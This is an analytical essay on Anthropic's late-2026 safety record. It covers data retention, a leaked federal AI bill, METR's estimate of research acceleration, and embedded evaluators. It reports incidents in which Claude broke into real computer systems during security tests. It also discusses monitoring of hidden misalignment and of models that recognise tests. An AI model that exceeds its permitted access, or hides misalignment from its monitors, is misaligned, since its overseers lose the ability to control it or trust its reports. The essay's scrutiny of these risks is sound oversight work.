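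Under SB 53, the state can fine Anthropic for breaking the commitments in its framework, but not those in its separate voluntary document. When Anthropic published the framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. About nine weeks later, it removed the pause from the voluntary document. Anthropic can reasonably reply that companies would promise only the legal minimum if every ambitious promise exposed them to fines, but this arrangement makes its most ambitious promises the easiest to withdraw.

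Anthropic announced the framework openly and explained why it was separate from the RSP, but one reader complained that the website made the text hard to copy or download.

### Keeping business customers' data

The dispute over data retention involves a smaller promise, but the commercial pressure is easier to see. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing zero data retention for its new Mythos-class models, starting with Claude Fable 5, and required records to be kept for 30 days. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explained that sophisticated attackers can spread their work across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it would miss them. It also worried about criminals using passwords stolen from legitimate customers.

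Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, saying they couldn't let an outside company store their confidential data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI announced a system that would monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic dropped its requirement less than three months after introducing it.

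Its replacement stores the records in cloud accounts that the customers control. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff. A bank whose password has been stolen would want to act on such a warning, but a customer that is itself misusing Claude has little reason to. However, the large regulated businesses that asked for the system are unlikely to be building weapons.

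This is a better outcome than Zarkesh's description of safety giving way to competition suggests. It is also surprisingly close to what Anthropic promised in the first RSP in 2023, almost three years before it needed a workable compromise. That policy required 30 days of records for ASL-3 models and allowed customers to keep them in their own cloud accounts.

The weak point is the transition. Anthropic announced the new system in September but planned to phase it in from later in the autumn. Until then, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. By its own reasoning, this would make it worse at detecting attacks spread across those customers' accounts. It could have kept the 30-day rule until the replacement was ready, at the risk of losing some of those customers to OpenAI. Anthropic was at least open about the choice, which it explained in the first paragraph of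 its announcement.

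## Whether Anthropic's lobbying matched its warnings

The laws a company asks for are a better test of its warnings than its internal policies, because it can't withdraw a law as Anthropic could withdraw its self-imposed promise to pause. Amodei's plan for pacing also needs governments, since only they can bind his rivals. Around the time he was calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's federal affairs team was showing congressional offices a draft bill that many safety advocates thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

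### What was in the draft

Anthropic stood by the draft when *Politico* published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bill represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had promoted since June, and called the framework's proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

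The draft would have required frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically assess the companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim thought the draft had better rules for company security and dealt better with containment failures and automated AI research. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the bill in some ways and weaker in others, but he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

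The rules for evaluators were one of the weaker parts. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule that fees couldn't depend on the result wouldn't prevent this, because evaluators would still want the company to hire them again the next year.

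The Commerce Department couldn't have fixed the problem later either. Hashim notes that the draft didn't let it set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger federal rule would have needed another act of Congress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) might arrive next year. It is hard to see why a company that expects AI to change so fast would want a law that would take so long to strengthen.

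### Which state laws it would have overridden

The draft federal bill would have preempted, or overridden, the parts of state AI laws that cover public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), child-safety and civil-rights laws would have remained in force.

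Others had proposed this trade before Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act handles preemption in much the same way, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that a bipartisan draft from June could also preempt three state laws on frontier developers. But Anthropic's draft would have gone further by also stopping state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin concluded that Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order blocking a frontier model.

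Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in the post that Mowshowitz reproduced. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He pointed out that federal law already preempts state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He also said the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and people's ability to sue for harm under common law, and favoured the states wherever its wording was ambiguous.

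Cimino's comparisons to nuclear reactors and medical devices do little to support his argument. States give up some authority over these products, but they give it to federal agencies that must license a reactor before it operates and approve most high-risk medical devices before sale. Anthropic's draft offered states a register of self-certified evaluators and a department that could go to court.

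His political argument is better. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't constrain regulation, so a company that wants a law has to offer them something. But preemption loses votes too. Bot Mutiny notes that Democrats had rejected some earlier proposals because they feared weakening the laws in California, Illinois and New York. Mowshowitz added that when a company circulates a bill, people treat it as what the company is asking for. If so, Anthropic had conceded preemption before the bargaining began.

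Cimino conceded to critics that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new version would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

### What the Commerce Department would have had to prove

Under the draft, only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could have suspended a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have had to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said, that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

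Calvin objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm to the public of leaving the model alone. A sensible judge would presumably do so anyway, but the draft did tell the judge to weigh the developer's losses. That would give the developer's lawyers statutory support that the government's lawyers would lack when they argued about the people the model might kill.

Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse. But he accepted that the bar couldn't be "so high that the power never gets used" when it was needed, and said Anthropic would keep discussing the point.

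Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison worked against him. Workplace dangers are ordinary, and a court can balance the harms against the benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Even so, US workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it.

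The government had done something like that to Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that in practice forced the company to withdraw its Fable model from the public. LawAI said this abruptly created "a de facto licensing regime" and argued that it showed how urgently Congress needed to write a proper framework. *Politico* reported that the decision came out of hurried phone calls between officials and Anthropic's executives. Mowshowitz also disliked the improvisation and wanted a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

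He nevertheless concluded, in a remark Hashim quotes, that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. That is a guess about motives, but the draft supports it. Anthropic had lost its best models in this way, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. It could have got that protection by asking for a prompt hearing after a model was blocked, but it proposed that the model stay available until the government had won in court.

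### How much harm would have counted

The draft set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Under that description, a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would not have qualified, no matter how many people the weapon might kill.

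Critics thought the threshold was too high. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the hacking incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have come near it. Mowshowitz regarded such thresholds as a compromise between people who worry about AI and an industry that wants to be left alone. He thought the worried side could now get better terms because it could point to a real case, the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

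Cimino answered that the figures came directly from California law, that they didn't absolve companies of liability, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The first point is fair, and Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the bipartisan June draft defined catastrophic risk with the same two numbers. But the California law, SB 53, uses them mainly to decide which dangers a company must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene at all. A high threshold does less damage in SB 53, because a company can still be stopped from causing a smaller danger that it didn't have to plan for or report.

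The word "imminent" may have mattered more than the numbers. In September, Amodei feared that badly aligned agents could cause damage hundreds of times the financial threshold within six to twelve months. But a judge could reasonably have found that a danger six months away wasn't imminent, and by the time it became imminent, the agents might already have been on other people's computers.

### One warning, step by step

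Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a new model on a Monday morning and concludes that it will soon let criminals carry out a cyberattack costing $3 billion. The draft would have worked roughly like this:

1. The evaluator has 72 hours from the end of the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, so the report must arrive by Thursday morning. The report doesn't stop anybody from using the model.
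2. The department decides whether to act. If it does, its officials have to build their own case, though Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside it.
3. The department asks the federal court in Washington for an order. No other federal agency or official can suspend the model in the meantime.
4. The judge decides afresh whether the danger is foreseeable, imminent and large enough, and considers what an order would cost the developer, its users and the public.
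5. If the government wins, the judge can suspend the model. If it loses, the developer can go ahead, and a state court can't step in to suspend the model on the same grounds.

With an estimate of $600 million and no serious injuries, the government could not have obtained an order. The company might still have held the model back voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Cimino also said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place, so Commerce might have used those again. In that case, the quickest way to stop a dangerous model would still have been the improvised method that people complained about in June.

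### A letter to Congress and a remark about second place

Two of Calvin's other examples concern what Anthropic told people in Washington. He attributes both statements to the company and names no individual.

In a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and said the incidents were not good evidence of "misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. If engineers set up a test wrongly, a model might reach a real computer system while treating it as part of the exercise. But the faulty setup only explains how Claude got access. What Claude did with that access is still evidence about the model, and researchers would need to investigate before ruling out a problem with its goals.

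The wording also mattered because legislators were reading it. Legislators who see an engineering slip will probably ask for better engineering, but those who think a model may have gone against its developers' wishes have a reason to want the power to block it. Amodei's September essay, which acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic, was much less reassuring.

The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" followed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The commitments were voluntary, and CBS News (2026) reported them under the headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's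 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In that setting, the remark would have pleased an administration that wanted to press ahead. It is also a blunt version of Anthropic's long-standing case for staying at the frontier, so it was probably sincere. But Amodei had called for a slowdown only weeks earlier, and a slowdown requires several companies to be willing to risk second place. Anyone at OpenAI who heard the remark would have had reason to doubt that Anthropic was willing to.

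### Anthropic's record on other laws

Still, Anthropic has supported more AI regulation than its critics' angriest posts suggest. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a Republican plan to freeze state AI laws for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked Congress to write federal transparency rules instead. A few months later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though doing so did it some political harm.

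The endorsement also shows that Anthropic found it easiest to support a law like SB 53, which it said would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Fines for companies that break their published commitments are a real improvement on trust alone, but the law gave officials little power to stop those companies.

Anthropic had been more hesitant about stronger powers. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion of the company's letter on the bill, quotes Anthropic's preference for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The company wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes and leave the choice of precautions largely to them. It called such catastrophes "still hypothetical" and said people were still working out the best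 practices. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic also complained that some of the main definitions in New York's RAISE bill were too broad or unclear.

The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company from causing harms it could pay for, but Anthropic was warning about disasters that the courts themselves might not survive. By June 2026 it had moved on from this position. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covered the framework on which the company later based its draft bill.

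The leaked draft therefore looks less like a sudden betrayal than its reception suggested. It required substantial disclosure, as had earlier laws Anthropic liked, and took a cautious approach to letting officials stop a company. But Anthropic was by then warning of a greater danger. Its position on state laws had also become hard to follow. Its head of state and local government relations had told *Politico* that the company hoped states would keep passing ever-stronger safety laws, while its federal team was circulating language that would have overridden several such laws.

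Amodei's explanations suggest poor coordination. In October he told Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December he said some congressional offices had requested the bill's text, his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and he hadn't read it himself.

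Cimino had also said that policymakers asked to see the ideas in legislative form, so that part of the story is consistent. The rest fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. If Amodei hadn't read the draft, it is weaker evidence that he secretly wanted weak rules. But not having read it is a surprising admission from a chief executive who had just written an essay asking governments to help slow the most dangerous technology in the world. Members of Congress vote on legislative text, and Anthropic had let its text diverge from its essays.

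### What changed on 30 November

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei argued that a federal law should include embedded evaluators and limits on RSI. He also took a clearer position on the states, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

This meets most of the objection to preemption. If Congress followed it, California could keep SB 53 and pass something stricter. It also goes well beyond Cimino's promise to make the wording more precise, since more precise wording would still limit how strict state laws could be. The words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for exceptions, and the most obvious possible exception is a state's power to suspend a model. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the principle but would allow preemption only of the specific things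 a federal law already covers.

Amodei wrote that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect them from being sued. He also wrote that liability alone isn't enough. This is a change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to rely mainly on deterrence. It makes less difference to the October draft, which according to Cimino already preserved state liability law. Calvin's complaint was about orders that stop a model before it hurts anyone, which a right to sue for damages afterwards doesn't replace.

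Amodei repeated the position on preemption in his December reply. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report with a translation of the reply, he admitted that the draft's preemption language had been too broad and said he would personally help push for stronger state and federal rules. He also said that regulation should allow companies to delay or even prevent the release of a model that might pose a serious safety risk, which companies can already do voluntarily. Calvin had objected to how much the government would have to prove before it could block a release, and neither this proposal, the floor for state laws, nor the promise on liability addresses that.

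## Whether Anthropic is speeding up self-improving AI, and whether outsiders can check

Officials would need information that mostly stays inside the company that built a model to prove that the model is dangerous. METR got an unusually close look at some of that information this autumn, when it tried to work out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its findings are relevant to the first charge in the MisAnthropic Statement, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

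### What METR got to see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the question for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on headcount, staff use of AI, the computing power used to train models, and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

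Some of the data covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't get to try these models and hadn't asked to. But METR had their scores and the dates when most employees could first use them, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. METR was more cautious, saying only that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

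### Where "twice as fast" comes from

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. If the index used to gain 10 points a year, METR's central estimate means that it now gains 19. Other ways of doing the analysis give quite different answers:

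| METR's analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well, and the lowest of their estimates shows hardly any acceleration.

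METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive. And its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most answers right, so the tests measure further progress poorly.

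METR's overall judgement also relies on evidence it couldn't publish. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that this evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures do. He may be right, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. "About twice as fast" is therefore a reasonable summary of what METR believes, but people who quote it as a measurement are overstating it.

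### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff estimated on average that the best model available inside the company sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR considered this very loose evidence.

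Even if the staff were right, Anthropic wouldn't be producing better models 12 times faster. Suppose writing code takes half the time in a research project and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project would still take 55% as long as before, because the other half hasn't changed. Researchers also have to wait for training runs, and experiments can fail just as easily when they're done quickly.

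Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled how much a researcher there can get done. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Those are strong assumptions about code written by AI, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. His estimate also covers only how much researchers produce, which can grow much faster than the quality of the models.

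For now, AI is mostly helping people do research. METR found that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff described "signs of life". This is well short of full recursive self-improvement (RSI), but it surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

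### Compute, chips and Claude's share of the work

Nathan Calvin pointed to Anthropic's chip design and its $500 billion of computing deals. If, as METR's finding suggests, faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the measured acceleration, the deals probably didn't cause it. They could matter a great deal later, because a company with more computing power can run more AI agents to do research.

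Calvin's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks is harder to interpret. It could mean that Claude runs important projects or that it does a lot of routine ones, and METR's finding about the limits of AI's independent work suggests that humans still handle most of the most important tasks. The trend may matter more than the current figure. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

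Todd's extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes the assumption more plausible, but Anthropic redacted METR's detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR looked or what it found.

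METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This would have tested Calvin's complaint better than anything on his list. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion. Companies may have good reasons to keep such figures private, but Anthropic had just asked its whole industry to give safety work time to catch up.

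### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

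METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left readers more certain than Anthropic itself was about the question they most wanted answered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

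METR published that review on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for it, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

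The distinction between expected and observed acceleration does not affect whether the threshold applies, because the policy covers both. But it lets Anthropic accept the threshold without saying that its August report was wrong. A kinder reading is that Anthropic was being cautious. METR's own estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old rate, so a cautious company might well decline to say it had observed a particular speed-up and act on its forecast instead, as an early warning is meant to allow. Still, Anthropic had recognised in August that it might already be past a factor of two, and it made a clear public statement about where it stood only after outside evaluators and a stock market listing prompted it.

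Models with this ability are also the ones for which version 3 of the RSP promises a delay, in two narrow cases.

### Anthropic, its rivals and the race

It takes different evidence to show that Anthropic is speeding itself up, that it is speeding up its rivals, and that the race would be slower without it. Anthropic's critics often move quickly from one claim to the next.

Few people dispute that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Amodei had said much the same in September. People disagree about how large the effect is and whether Anthropic should be doing this, given Amodei's view that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

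There is less evidence that Anthropic is speeding up its rivals. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the field, and Zarkesh has described ways in which Anthropic may have done so, but neither estimates the size of the effect. Anthropic's defence of its redactions is some indirect evidence, because it says the redacted details could accelerate other developers. If it is right, its methods could speed up the field even if it is careful about what it publishes, because staff change jobs and competitors may work out what it did.

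But rivals have also influenced Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model in 2024, and Anthropic followed. Rivals can also use their own models to do research. Amodei says self-improvement is starting across the industry. If every leading company is discovering it independently, Anthropic is less to blame for the others' progress.

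The claim that the race would be slower without Anthropic matters most to the argument over whether the company should exist, and it has the weakest evidence. METR studied one company's progress, so its figures can't show what OpenAI or Google would have done if that company had never existed. If Anthropic's rivals are only a month behind, as CA23 believes, they would presumably have reached the same point soon anyway. But they may be that close because they have been chasing Anthropic for years, in which case the small gap is a sign of its influence. Karnofsky and Zarkesh, who both know the company from the inside, disagree about this. Anyone very confident about the answer is probably relying more on a general view of competition than on knowledge of Anthropic.

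### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR was also examining whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this question with a long chain of claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning roughly the skill to do harm undetected.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
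3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is also unlikely to do much harm.
5. If misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appears only in certain situations, did lead a model towards catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. They would be only somewhat likely to do so if hidden misalignment affected all of the model's behaviour.

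Anthropic lists ways its assessment could be wrong. The models might be better at hiding things than it believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it realises. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which could catch errors in the reasoning but is poor evidence that Claude is safe.

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic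 had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it should worry Anthropic more than most of what its critics have written this autumn. Anthropic bases its claim to be careful on its alignment work and safeguards, while METR was reassured mostly by what the models couldn't do. If METR is right that the models are improving twice as fast as before, METR's main reason for thinking them safe is also weakening faster.

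METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's arguments in May, when it reviewed the part of the previous risk report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It found that Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also complained that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Three months later, METR began trying to measure this speedup.

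Both Anthropic and its critics can cite these reviews, because independent experts keep agreeing with the company's conclusions while finding its reasons inadequate. The critics have the stronger case, since Anthropic will need good reasons when its models become dangerous enough for the conclusion to be in doubt. But Anthropic exposed itself to this embarrassing criticism by inviting METR in, and few of its competitors have submitted their own arguments to the same kind of review.

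### What embedded evaluators can do

METR wrote its October review under old terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Five days before the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a closer arrangement. This fulfils the promise Amodei made in September.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

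Access alone won't make the evaluations good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Her point is a good one, though she has some stake in the subject because Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.

Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report that quotes Anthropic's post). These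 terms are a clear improvement on paper, but METR's November assessment isn't a fair test of them because Anthropic could still redact anything that wasn't public. How much Anthropic can redact under the new terms will depend largely on how broadly it interprets "architecture".

The evaluators can't stop anything Anthropic does, because Amodei gave them only the job of checking and reporting. If they found that a training run was dangerous, they could tell Anthropic and, within the limits on publication, everybody else. They have very good access but, unlike bank supervisors, no legal power to act on what they find.

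They also have reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. METR said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team that assessed acceleration had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict, which is about as much as it could do. The field is small, and frontier companies often want to hire the people best able to judge them.

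Even so, outside scrutiny has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Catching mistakes while preparing records for an outsider is one of the more ordinary benefits of an audit, and perhaps one of the most reliable.

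### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets.

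People who fear an AI race should take that argument seriously, since it would be odd to accuse Anthropic of speeding up its rivals and also demand that it publish its best methods for speeding up research. But a company protecting its profits would redact the same things and give the same reason, so readers can't tell which motive decided a borderline case. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

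The argument also doesn't cover everything Anthropic withheld. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic said it thought its research might already be going twice as fast. Publishing that would have been safe, because no competitor could have used it to train a better model, and voters and legislators need facts like it. There is more reason to withhold estimates of how well a particular training method works, but Anthropic's case for doing so would be stronger if it had been more forthcoming about its overall conclusions.

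Cotra has a more basic worry about asking evaluators to settle these questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator who sees Anthropic's private records has to make a judgement, whereas an accountant can compare a bank's with accepted rules. Other researchers can't learn from that judgement or correct it unless they see the evidence too. On this view, the redactions inconvenience the public and also slow the development of the standards that future evaluators will need.

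Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena the unredacted version from Anthropic. Legislators could study the evidence without publishing Anthropic's methods, and unlike METR, they wouldn't need the company's permission for another review. But this wouldn't help other researchers much, and secrets can leak from Congress too.

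## Whether money has compromised the company or its critics

METR takes no payment for reviewing Anthropic, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as self-interested. Many others in the dispute have more money at stake. Anthropic's founders and staff own stock in the company, safety organisations may soon receive donations from them, and some critics work for rivals or for campaigns that need donors.

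Anthropic employees who own shares have a personal reason to care what investors think, and the sums involved have grown very quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, and that it then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. At the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion. Nolan reported nine days later that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

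### What shareholders can and can't do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things they have to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

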